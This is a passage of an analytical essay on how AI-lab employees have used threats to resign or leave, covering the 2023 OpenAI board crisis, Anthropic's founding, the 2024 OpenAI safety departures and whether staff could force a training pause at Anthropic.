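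Some senior people were loyal enough to Altman to resign before anyone had offered them a job at Microsoft, but loyalty cannot explain 747 signatures. Murati signed, yet she had given Sutskever much of the material he used against Altman. In testimony shown to the jury in May 2026, she said that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She evidently thought OpenAI was better off with him than without most of its staff.

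The board's silence gave even doubters a reason to sign. The signatories complained that the directors had never produced written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests. A summary of Keach Hagey's 2025 book, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, also concludes that the board failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go. In court in 2026, Toner said that no single event had caused the dismissal. She described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). An employee who had heard this in November 2023 might still have signed, but could have weighed it against the risk of losing the company.

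Some people signed because colleagues expected them to. Business Insider and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher and one of the few who refused, both reported this pressure. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner agreed that the directors should resign but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace them. The letter did call for two independent directors. But one of the two people it suggested, Bret Taylor, had close ties to Altman, according to WIRED, and the letter made no demands about the other seats.

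According to Aschenbrenner's account in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, a company lawyer asked him whether he was loyal and what he had been doing during the board crisis before OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. OpenAI gave a different reason for dismissing him, and his case alone does not prove that the company punished people for not signing. But it suggests that employees who worried about being among the few who refused had some reason to worry.

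The signers may have been bluffing more about joining Microsoft than about leaving OpenAI. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) quotes a former employee who had stayed in touch with staff and called the letter "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". A current employee said that nobody had wanted to work at Microsoft, which staff thought was big and slow. But insiders also said that people were ready to leave OpenAI and would have looked for jobs at other AI start-ups. That was enough for the threat to work, because OpenAI would have lost the same people wherever they went.

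A handful of people gave these interviews anonymously in December 2023, when the signers had already won and were free to be candid or to boast. The 2026 testimony is on the record and under oath, but it comes mostly from executives and directors. The several hundred engineers who made up most of the list have said little.

### Sutskever's signature

Sutskever is the hardest signer to explain. He had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, and in a 52-page memo to the outside directors he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". On Friday he voted to dismiss Altman. On Monday he wrote that he deeply regretted his part in it and signed a letter calling the directors, himself included, incapable of overseeing OpenAI.

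Sutskever had not withdrawn the accusations. In court in May 2026, he repeated that Altman's conduct was no way to reach a grand goal such as safe AI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* quotes his reason for reversing himself: "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed". Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* reported that he also called the reversal a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

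He was probably not guided mainly by money, since he helped to dismiss Altman while the tender offer was pending. He also said in his deposition that on the Saturday after the firing he had not been concerned about losing his equity, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. His shares were worth about $7 billion by the time he testified, but that figure reflects two and a half years of growth after the crisis.

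His own explanation fits the evidence better. He had badly misjudged the staff. Hagey wrote that he expected them to cheer, but he testified that he expected them not to feel strongly either way. He stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and at first did not know about the revolt or Microsoft's plans. Meanwhile, colleagues pressed him to change sides. When he understood that OpenAI might lose nearly everyone, he decided that preserving the company mattered more to him than removing Altman.

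So Sutskever's signature is better read as evidence of how the threat affected a decision-maker than as a threat to leave. In terms of the earlier inequality, his estimate of q × D rose within three days from almost nothing to more than he could accept, while his opinion of Altman did not change. Leaders who give in to staff may still disagree with them, and may return to their old course once the danger has passed.

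### Would the same conditions hold for a pause at Anthropic?

The signers defeated the only body that could dismiss Altman, though they were not rejecting a safety rule, because the board never told them he had broken one. Few critics were satisfied with the oversight that followed. The new directors hired a law firm to investigate the affair. Mowshowitz, drawing on the New Yorker's reporting, criticises the inquiry's narrow scope and the failure to release a report.

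A much smaller episode from OpenAI's early years comes closer to what Anthropic's staff would be attempting. Executives had discussed raising money by playing governments off against one another, so that each would be afraid not to contribute. They dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, who then worked on policy there, told the New Yorker that losing staff always seemed to matter more to Altman than the danger of provoking a conflict between great powers. Brockman has said that he was not serious about the idea. If he was serious, a few employees stopped a reckless plan without a letter or an offer from Microsoft, but the executives gave up little, because the scheme had not yet raised any money.

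A long pause would cost Anthropic a great deal, and most of the conditions that helped OpenAI's staff would then be missing.

Individual researchers could find work easily, but probably no company would hire everyone who left Anthropic. OpenAI had about 770 employees, and replacing a $2 million package for each would have cost roughly $1.5 billion. Anthropic has about 5,300, and their unearned restricted stock units alone were worth $85 billion at the listing. It is also unclear who would make such an offer to people who had quit to slow AI development. A competitor would hire them to speed up its own AI development, which would defeat their purpose and support Anthropic's argument that a pause by one company only helps its rivals. Nonprofits and governments might share their aims but could hire only a fraction of the staff who left.

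Anthropic's staff would also have more trouble finding a leader. OpenAI's staff rallied round Altman, who had been pushed out as chief executive and wanted to return, whereas Anthropic's staff would be making demands of their chief executive. One of the other founders could lead them, and perhaps a respected head of research could too. Without such a leader, employees would have to trust one another to go first.

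Anthropic staff could make a clear demand if they worded it carefully. "Do not start the next training run until an outside evaluator has tested the new safeguards" is nearly as easy to check as "bring back Altman". "Pause until it is safe" would be harder to check, and Anthropic could respond by offering a six-week pause when staff had hoped for six months. That offer would satisfy some of the signers and split the group.

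Even a clear demand for a pause takes much longer to enforce than the demand to reinstate Altman. OpenAI's staff had to stay united for less than two days, and the board could not easily have dismissed Altman again the following week. Anthropic's leaders could agree to a six-month pause and then resume training after three months. Staff would have to be ready to revolt again at that point, after the job offers had lapsed and people had gone back to their projects.

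Anthropic's staff could easily collect signatures in the open, since a shared document can circulate among 5,300 people as easily as among 770. At OpenAI, the rising total drew in undecided employees. But if a demand for a pause stalled at 300 names, under 6% of Anthropic's staff, everyone else would see that the signers were isolated, and managers would know who they were.

Anthropic also depends less on any one group of employees than OpenAI's board did on its whole workforce. No company could survive losing 97% of its people, but Anthropic's leaders include experienced AI researchers who could keep projects going after a partial walkout. Because nearly everyone at OpenAI signed the threat to resign, the revolt is weak evidence of what a threat from a few dozen senior people would achieve.

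Anthropic's staff would have the opposite financial incentives. The table compares an OpenAI employee who hoped to sell $1 million of shares in 2023 with the hypothetical Anthropic researcher after the listing, again assuming that a pause would cut Anthropic's share price by 20%.

| Outcome | OpenAI employee | Anthropic researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders give in | Sells $1 million of shares as planned | Loses about $1 million on her vested shares |
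| Leaders refuse and the signers leave | Old shares may be worthless, but Microsoft has promised to match pay | Loses $4 million in unvested shares |
| Leaders refuse and the signers stay | Sale collapses or goes ahead at a lower price | Keeps her shares, but leaders take her next threat less seriously |

OpenAI's employees did best financially if their letter succeeded, whereas Anthropic's researchers would lose money even if they won a pause. They would do best financially if nobody asked for one, so those who asked would have to care enough about safety to accept the loss. Some employees care that much, but a movement that needs such people will grow more slowly than one that also attracts those who want to protect their savings.

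Investors would also switch from supporting the staff to opposing them. In 2023 they had no power to remove OpenAI's directors, but they helped the staff force them out. Most of Anthropic's shareholders would presumably oppose a long pause, and leaders who refused the staff's demand could expect the share price to rise.

The conditions of the OpenAI revolt would fit a different dispute at Anthropic much better. Suppose the directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust dismissed Amodei because they thought he was neglecting safety. Staff would then have a leader to follow and a simple demand. Investors might well support them, and employees worried about their shares would have a reason to sign. The trustees must know this, and it could make them hesitate to use their strongest power even when they had good grounds.

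They could improve their chances by telling staff what they had found. Sutskever sent his memo to the outside directors as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman, who he feared would make the discussions go away. The secrecy helped the board dismiss Altman on the Friday, but it meant that hundreds of employees had not seen the evidence against him when they decided on the Monday whether to threaten to resign.

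## Leaving to start a rival: how Anthropic began

OpenAI's staff won in 2023 without having to leave. Three years earlier, a much smaller group had left and founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors. When employees are able to start a rival, their employer risks losing not only their work but also customers, investors and recruits. Anthropic's founders had this kind of leverage as employees, and some of their own staff might now try to use it on them.

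### Who left and what they had built

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported that at least eleven people left, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, who had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy.

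The group included several people who had built OpenAI's language models. Amodei had set the company's research direction with Ilya Sutskever and led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Tom Brown was first author on the GPT-3 paper. Brown, Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had worked on the scaling laws paper of January 2020, which measured how language models improve with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Chris Olah studied what happens inside neural networks, and Jack Clark ran OpenAI's policy work.

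### Why they say they left, and what others say

Amodei's account has become harsher. In OpenAI's announcement he thanked Altman and said that everyone shared the goal of safe AI. He later told Fortune (2023) about a group inside OpenAI that had formed strong shared beliefs after making GPT-2 and GPT-3. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, recorded in 2024, he named two such beliefs, that models keep improving as they grow and that safety work has to grow with them. He denied that the group left over Microsoft's investment or over selling products, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that OpenAI's leaders had not been "taking these things seriously".

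By June 2026 he was openly accusing OpenAI's leaders of dishonesty. In a Bloomberg interview, transcribed as *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that the two sides disagreed about safety but that this alone was "not sufficient to leave". He said it was hard to stay because he could not trust the people in charge or believe their stated motives. Daniela Amodei put it more gently, telling an audience at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the founders were "running towards something versus running away from something".

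Journalists give more weight to power and personal grievances. In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao accepts that the group disagreed with OpenAI about safety but concludes that Dario Amodei also wanted more control over how AI developed. She reports that members of the group complained to individual directors that Altman let people believe they had a say over the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 when he had already decided. A 2026 Wall Street Journal account by Hagey and Jin, republished by To Vima, describes years of quarrels over credit and rank. In 2018, for example, Amodei was angry to learn that Altman and Greg Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him.

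These accounts mostly fit together. Someone who thinks a chief executive misleads colleagues about dangerous technology will want that executive to have less power, and may want more for himself. Amodei gave his harshest version while running a competitor that was about to go public, so he had a reason to make OpenAI look untrustworthy. The friendly statements of 2020 are no more reliable, since both sides then had reasons to part politely. The departure was probably both a safety-motivated exit and a struggle for control.

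### What they tried first

Before they left OpenAI, the Amodeis spent about three years trying to change how it worked. Hagey and Jin describe three occasions when one of the Amodeis set a condition for staying at the company or in a particular job.

| When | Condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | Dario would stay if Brockman and Sutskever were not in charge | Altman agreed, but Dario soon learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire him |
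| During early work on the GPT models | Daniela offered to give up leading the language project rather than let Brockman join it | Altman asked her to stay, and Brockman stayed off the project |
| Late 2020 | Dario wanted to report directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman | Dario left within weeks |

Daniela's offer worked because Altman had to give up very little. The 2018 promise also asked little of him, but Dario came to think that Altman had undercut it almost immediately. By late 2020 Altman would have had to give up much more. He would have lost his authority over the head of research and perhaps Brockman as well. He also asked too late, after a group had formed around Dario to start a company.

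None of these conditions concerned a safety rule. The closest case is from 2017, when executives dropped the idea of selling advanced AI to rival governments after employees talked about quitting. Amodei thought the idea was close to treason and considered resigning, according to To Vima. But no published account describes the group telling Altman they would leave unless he delayed GPT-3, though his handling of its release was one of their main complaints. The Amodeis did use the possibility of leaving to bargain over who held power, but there is no sign that they used the final walkout as a threat to win a safer policy.

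They also had a reason not to bargain for long. Hao quotes one of them as saying the group was "on a clock", because each generation of models cost more to train than the last. If they had waited another year or two to see whether Altman would change, they might not have been able to afford to start a competitor.

### What changed at OpenAI

OpenAI lost its head of research and the lead author of its best-known paper, but any damage is hard to see in its later products. It launched ChatGPT in November 2022, less than two years after the departure. Sutskever and many other researchers had stayed, and those who left had published much of what they knew. OpenAI might have moved faster if the group had not left, but nobody can measure that.

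There is little sign that the resignations themselves made OpenAI more careful. In the same announcement, OpenAI gave Mira Murati a new role covering research, product and partnerships, and Altman called making AI safer a key part of it. He gave her the role partly because she had led the launch of the company's first commercial product. But in a long memo during his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei had contrasted companies that sell products with companies that work for the public good, and argued that the best mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

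Altman may not have expected the new competitor to matter much. OpenAI's announcement said the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research", and Altman looked forward to working with it. Because leaders respond to the damage they expect, the departing staff had little leverage in December 2020, however much business Anthropic later took from OpenAI.

### A better example or a faster race

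Amodei argues that the founders influenced OpenAI more from outside than they could have from within. On the podcast he called it "incredibly unproductive" to argue with someone else's vision. He recommends leaving with people you trust and running a company in a way that customers and recruits prefer, so that competitors have to copy it. In the 2026 interview he added that companies that behave badly look worse as more of the industry behaves well, and then grudgingly follow.

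There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own. Anthropic has also attracted many of OpenAI's engineers. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors even considered merging the two companies and letting Anthropic's leaders run the result, which would have given the Amodeis far more power than they had as OpenAI employees. But Anthropic published its framework almost three years after its founders left OpenAI, and companies that followed it in writing such a policy can also follow it in loosening one.

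Critics reply that the founders had helped to start the race. According to Hao, when some colleagues wanted to scale up gradually, Amodei insisted on training GPT-3 on ten thousand chips at once. He wanted OpenAI to build the model as fast as possible but hold back its release. So when his group left, OpenAI lost senior people who wanted it to be more careful about releasing models and more honest about how it made decisions, rather than people who wanted slower research. Their exit weakened what Hirschman calls voice, the pressure for change from inside an organization.

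Anthropic at first held back its model and then competed hard. It later wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. A pitch to investors that leaked in April 2023 described an Anthropic model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. That July, Claude could take in about 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, roughly three times as many as ChatGPT.

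Some critics also see Anthropic as repeating OpenAI's history. Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI partly because they distrusted DeepMind under Google's ownership, and the Amodeis founded Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI. People who worried about AI supported each new company as the responsible one, and each came to depend on large technology companies for money and computing power.

A competitor also makes it harder for those who stay behind to get a delay. After 2021, an OpenAI researcher who wanted to postpone a model had to persuade leaders who could lose customers to Anthropic in the meantime. By starting a rival, Anthropic's founders had raised C in the earlier inequality, which is what a company loses by keeping a promise. Anthropic later gave up its own promise to pause for much the same reason.

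Whether the founders did more good than harm depends largely on how quickly others would have built such models without them. Hao argues that before ChatGPT, no other company was ready to spend so heavily on scaling. If she is right, the founders' work at OpenAI probably did more to speed up the race than their resignation did, and by December 2020 they could not undo that work. The case for leaving is stronger if one considers only the choice they faced then, when OpenAI was already selling GPT-3.

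They could have left without starting another AI developer. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked with Amodei on training models from human feedback, left OpenAI at about the same time and founded a small research nonprofit. Its evaluation team later became METR, which now reviews Anthropic's risk reports. An evaluator can't take a company's customers, so it puts much less commercial pressure on the company's leaders, but it also doesn't add a competitor to the AI race.

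### Could a group of leavers do it again?

**Money.** Anthropic started on sums that would hardly register in its accounts today.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | First funding round |
| 2022 | $580 million | Second funding round, when Anthropic had about 40 staff |
| April 2023 | $1 billion | Planned spending over 18 months on one new model |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | Payments due under existing commitments, mostly for computing |

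Anthropic (2021) announced that its first funding round came from investors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round in 2022, according to Anthropic, and his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed later that year. Several of these investors were themselves worried about AI.

Today, few people with that motive could pay for a full-scale competitor. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found $895.4 billion in the prospectus of 2 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gave the total eight days later, which included some other purchases and leases, as $900.9 billion. Anthropic will pay most of this after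 2027, so a fairer comparison is the $70.7 billion due within a year, or about $194 million a day. Anthropic's first two funding rounds together would cover less than four days of that.

But a new company would not need to serve Anthropic's customers, and it could begin with research on smaller models. Anthropic's staff could even pay for that stage themselves. Ten early employees who put in $50 million each would raise $500 million, four times Anthropic's first round, though they might have to wait for the lock-up to end. To train a model as strong as Claude, they would probably still need backing from a chip maker or a cloud company, which would expect products.

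Californian law makes it easy to leave for a competitor or start one. *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2024), on Justia, voids contracts that stop people from practising a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. A newer section, *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*, on Public.Law, makes such contracts unenforceable wherever and whenever someone signed them, and lets employees sue an employer that tries to use one. Courts in other countries may not follow that rule, so Anthropic's staff abroad could have less protection.

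Employers can still sue over trade secrets. In some other places, a company can try to block a former employee's new job by arguing that the work would inevitably reveal its secrets. A Californian court rejected that argument in 2002, according to IPWatchdog's *When Trade Secret Claims Become Non-Competes by Another Name* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that when Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI for hiring away eight of its employees, a judge dismissed the case because xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, though she let it revise the claim. After Apple sued OpenAI, the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of a competitor's staff is legal in California, but that using confidential documents they took with them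 would be a problem. A group leaving Anthropic could therefore use its general skill but would have to rebuild the code and models from scratch.

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence that June with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It raised $1 billion within three months, about eight times Anthropic's first round. *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that the company was valued at about $30 billion in 2025 and that only 33 people were listed as staff on LinkedIn. According to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), the chip maker Nvidia bought a large stake in July 2026, reportedly for $5 billion, and Safe Superintelligence said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year.

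A famous founder can still raise billions without a product. Safe Superintelligence had raised $7 billion before the Nvidia deal, and with another $5 billion it could cover about two months of Anthropic's commitments. It had still released nothing by late August, when Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a launch might be near. The company is a poor test of Amodei's theory because it keeps its research secret, so OpenAI can't copy its safety practices.

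Murati also left OpenAI in 2024, and founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. It raised about $2 billion that year but struggled to keep its founding team. Two co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI in January 2026. Safe Superintelligence lost Gross within about a year of its founding. An established company can weaken a young competitor by hiring the few people the competitor depends on, and it can afford to pay them a great deal.

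These cases suggest that leavers can still start a company easily but will struggle to catch up with the leaders. Even a small chance of success could affect a decision, though. In the earlier worked example, forty departures would cost Anthropic $3 billion, leaders put the chance of them at 0.2, and keeping the promise would cost $1 billion. Suppose the leavers might also build a competitor that would cost Anthropic $100 billion, and call the chance of that p. Leaders would keep the promise if

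**0.2 × (3 + 100p) > 1**

which is true when p is above 2%. In 2021 a few of the best researchers might have had a better chance than that. Forty people leaving Anthropic today might not, unless they found a much cheaper way to train models.

Someone who wants Anthropic to pause also has little reason to found another frontier developer. That would add a competitor to the race, and Anthropic's leaders could cite it as another company that would not wait. Starting a rival makes more sense for people who want to build the same technology under leaders they trust, as the Amodeis did.

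### Would founders who left once take the threat more seriously?

Anthropic's founders know how quickly a group of senior researchers can decide to leave, and that it is probably too late by the time a chief executive pleads with them to stay. They may therefore notice discontent among senior staff earlier than Altman did. They could respond by giving those people more say, or by moving them off important projects before they organise.

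Amodei would find it awkward to call such a group disloyal, because he has publicly advised people to do what they were doing. But the same advice could make him more relaxed about losing them. He said in 2026 that he was "completely at peace" with OpenAI going its own way, and that the market and public opinion would decide who was right. If he feels the same about people who leave Anthropic, he could wish them luck and carry on. He also knows better than most how much money they would need to start a rival.

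Anthropic's founders are harder to pressure than OpenAI's leaders were in 2020, because they hold 50.1% of the general vote. The group at OpenAI could take its complaints to directors who had the power to dismiss Altman. At Anthropic, only directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could provide a similar check on the founders.

Amodei's explanation of why he left OpenAI suggests that complaints about his sincerity would alarm him most. He said that disagreement about safety had not been enough to make him leave, and that people at Anthropic disagree with him and with one another. He might see a senior group's request for a six-month pause as part of this ordinary disagreement. He would have more reason to expect the group to leave together if its members said they no longer believed what he told them about safety.

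## Resigning one by one: OpenAI in 2024

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI as a group, planning to start a company. In 2024 more than a dozen of OpenAI's safety staff left separately, mostly within a few months, for different reasons and without a shared demand. Months earlier, nearly all of OpenAI's employees had won Altman's return by threatening to leave together. The separate resignations helped change how OpenAI treated people who left, but had little effect on how it built and released its models.

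### Who left and what reasons they gave

| Date in 2024 | Who | Reason given at the time | Safety-motivated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | Had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders | Yes |
| 14 May | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist | A project that mattered to him personally | Not by his own account |
| 17 May | Jan Leike, head of alignment | Safety came second to products, and his team was short of computing power | Yes |
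| August | John Schulman, co-founder | Wanted to concentrate on alignment research, at Anthropic | Not a protest, by his own account |
| October | Miles Brundage, senior adviser on AGI readiness | Wanted to publish freely and work on problems across the industry | Partly |
| End of the year | Rosie Campbell, AGI Readiness team | OpenAI was dissolving her team, and she saw no similar work there | Partly |

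Kokotajlo told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work). Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reports that he was already thinking of leaving before the board crisis of November 2023, and that the loss of three safety-minded directors "sort of sealed the deal". Campbell had a similar worry, and testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). When the staff brought Altman back, they also removed the directors most likely to listen to a safety complaint, and some safety researchers then saw less point in staying to argue.

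Sutskever left without a public complaint. In the message that OpenAI (2024) published, Altman praised him and mentioned only a "personally meaningful" project. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Yet he had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier and had not withdrawn his accusations of dishonesty. His farewell is therefore poor evidence of what he thought, and also poor evidence of a protest, because he never said he left over OpenAI's safety work.

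Leike, who had run the Superalignment team with Sutskever, gave his reasons three days later. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his closing appeal to the remaining staff to change the company's culture themselves. His resignation warned colleagues and the public, but he did not ask staff to follow him out or name anything OpenAI could do to bring him back.

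Schulman said he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Brundage's departure is harder to classify, because he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI but presented his decision mainly as a search for independence. OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team when he left. Its members could look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell chose to leave. She resigned after the reorganisation, so her exit could not have deterred it.

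### The promise of 20% of computing power

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the computing power researchers need to train models and run experiments on them. The promise was hard to check because OpenAI never explained how it would spread the computing power over the four years.

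*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) describes several readings of the promise that a person familiar with the team's work thought possible. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. Depending on the reading, it would have owed the team very different amounts over the roughly ten months the team lasted.

| Reading of the promise | Units due after ten months |
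|---|---|
| 20 units every year for four years | About 17 |
| 5 units every year for four years | About 4 |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then the rest | Less than 1 |

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%, but on the two slower readings, OpenAI did not yet owe it that much. As stronger evidence, they said that the team received far less than 20% in the company's quarterly budgets, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The shortage held back the team's more ambitious research. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

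The six sources were anonymous, and nobody has published figures for what the team received. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. It might have kept the slowest version of the promise until May 2024, but it then dissolved the team, reassigned the roughly 25 people still on it and gave no other team the task for which it had promised the computing power. At the beginning of August, after five senators had asked about the promise, Altman said that at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources would go to safety work across the whole company. That commitment is much easier to meet, because it could cover routine tests of new products. OpenAI probably broke the promise as most of the team understood it.

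The vague wording also made it hard for the team to enforce the promise by threatening to resign. If OpenAI had owed the team a fixed number of chips by a certain date, its members could have agreed to leave if the chips did not arrive. Instead, OpenAI refused a series of requests, and an executive could explain each refusal as an ordinary budget decision. Even people close to the team disagreed about when things had gone wrong. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after the board crisis, while another said it had existed from the start.

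Sutskever's absence made this worse. He never returned to work after the crisis, although he remained an employee until May. According to Kahn's sources, nobody else on the team had enough political capital to win arguments about computing power. This is the damage Hirschman feared from exit, since executives could refuse the team's requests more easily once it had lost its most influential advocate.

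### How many safety staff left

In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained, which means roughly 14 (47%) had left. He made the count himself, four months after he had resigned, and OpenAI did not confirm it. He still had friends doing safety work there, so he was well placed to know who had gone.

Other lists make the number of departures plausible. Goldman lists ten people besides Kokotajlo. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024) adapts a list of seven safety researchers who had left by May, which adds four more names, for a total of 15. Not all of them resigned in protest. OpenAI dismissed two, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, and Schulman said he had no complaint about support for his research. Kokotajlo said he could not speak for everyone's reasons, though he suspected that many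 shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it.

The starting figure of 30 is less certain. The Superalignment team alone still had about 25 members when it closed. Adding Sutskever, Leike and the six or more researchers who, by Kahn's count, had recently left other teams brings the total to at least 33, not counting safety staff who remained elsewhere in the company. Kokotajlo may have used a narrower definition of AGI safety. If the group started with 45 people, for instance, 14 departures would be 31% of it, which is serious but well short of half.

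Fourteen people were also less than 2% of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees in November 2023. OpenAI could lose them without delaying a product, and Kokotajlo described no plan to make the departures more damaging. "It's not been like a coordinated thing," he told Goldman, adding that people were "individually giving up". Because they left over several months, the company could reassign their work each time, and its leaders never faced a threat that 14 safety researchers would all leave on the same day unless they changed course.

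### Paying for the right to speak

Until May 2024, an employee who left OpenAI in protest could lose much more than their unvested equity. The company's exit paperwork worked roughly as follows.

1. A departing employee received an agreement that banned them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their life. It also banned them from revealing that the agreement existed.
2. If they refused to sign, they could lose the equity that had already vested.
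3. If they signed and later criticised the company, they could lose it then.

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reposted the passage in which the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper first described these terms. Under an ordinary vesting schedule, people who leave early lose the equity they haven't yet earned, but under OpenAI's terms even people who had worked there for years could lose equity they had already earned if they spoke out after leaving.

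OpenAI could also pressure former staff without cancelling their units, because they depended on tender offers to sell them. Fortune (2024) reports that earlier sales had made it harder for former employees to take part and had penalised those who joined competitors, so a researcher thinking of moving to Anthropic had particular reason to worry.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, puts the equity he risked at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo wrote that it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, losing it would have left the family with at most about $350,000. He ended up keeping the equity, but he could not have known that he would when he resigned. Refusing to sign left him free to express his opinion, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still prevented him from publishing all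 the evidence for it.

Kokotajlo's willingness to accept that loss made his criticism more believable, since he was plainly not complaining for money. It also helped make the secret terms public. Other former employees could not easily explain their silence, because doing so would have broken the agreement. Once Kokotajlo said openly that he had given up equity to avoid signing, people could ask why leaving OpenAI had required such a choice.

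After that, the company moved quickly:

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 May | Vox describes the exit agreement |
| 18 May | Altman apologises, says he did not know about the equity provision and says the paperwork has been under revision for about a month |
| 22 May | Vox publishes leaked documents, and executives answer questions from staff |
| 23 May | OpenAI promises not to cancel vested units and releases most former staff from the ban on criticism |
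| June | OpenAI tells employees that current and former staff can take part equally in its annual share sales |

The leaked documents made Altman's apology harder to believe. According to Business Insider, he had signed papers in April 2023 that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity and gave the company broad powers over that equity. Gizmodo reported that other senior executives had signed similar documents. Altman may not have read every clause he signed. But the terms were in both the company's legal documents and the paperwork it gave departing staff, so they were not something a single manager had made up.

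OpenAI's defence was that it had never taken anyone's vested equity. Commenters on the LessWrong thread *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* objected that the problem was the threat to take it. The fact that OpenAI never did so could mean that it was lenient, or that it had no need to carry out the threat because nearly everyone had signed and kept quiet.

The reversal had one exception. OpenAI told CNBC, as Quartz reported, that it would release former staff "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Such agreements are more common when senior people negotiate their departures, so the people who knew most about OpenAI's leaders may have remained bound the longest.

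### The letter on a right to warn

On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, one of the organisers. The other two came from Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously, which suggests they still feared the consequences.

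The signers asked AI companies not to ban criticism of their handling of risks, or punish it by taking away equity. They also asked companies to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body, and to allow open criticism as long as trade secrets are protected. Finally, they asked companies not to retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

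The letter was about the conditions under which the signers could speak and contained little about what they would say. Platformer found the charges thin. In the newspaper article that accompanied the letter, Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was that Microsoft was believed to have put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, then later acknowledged that it had run small tests that a joint safety board had not reviewed beforehand. Until Microsoft corrected its denial, an outsider could easily have dismissed the complaint, and the people who could have supported it with more evidence were still under confidentiality agreements.

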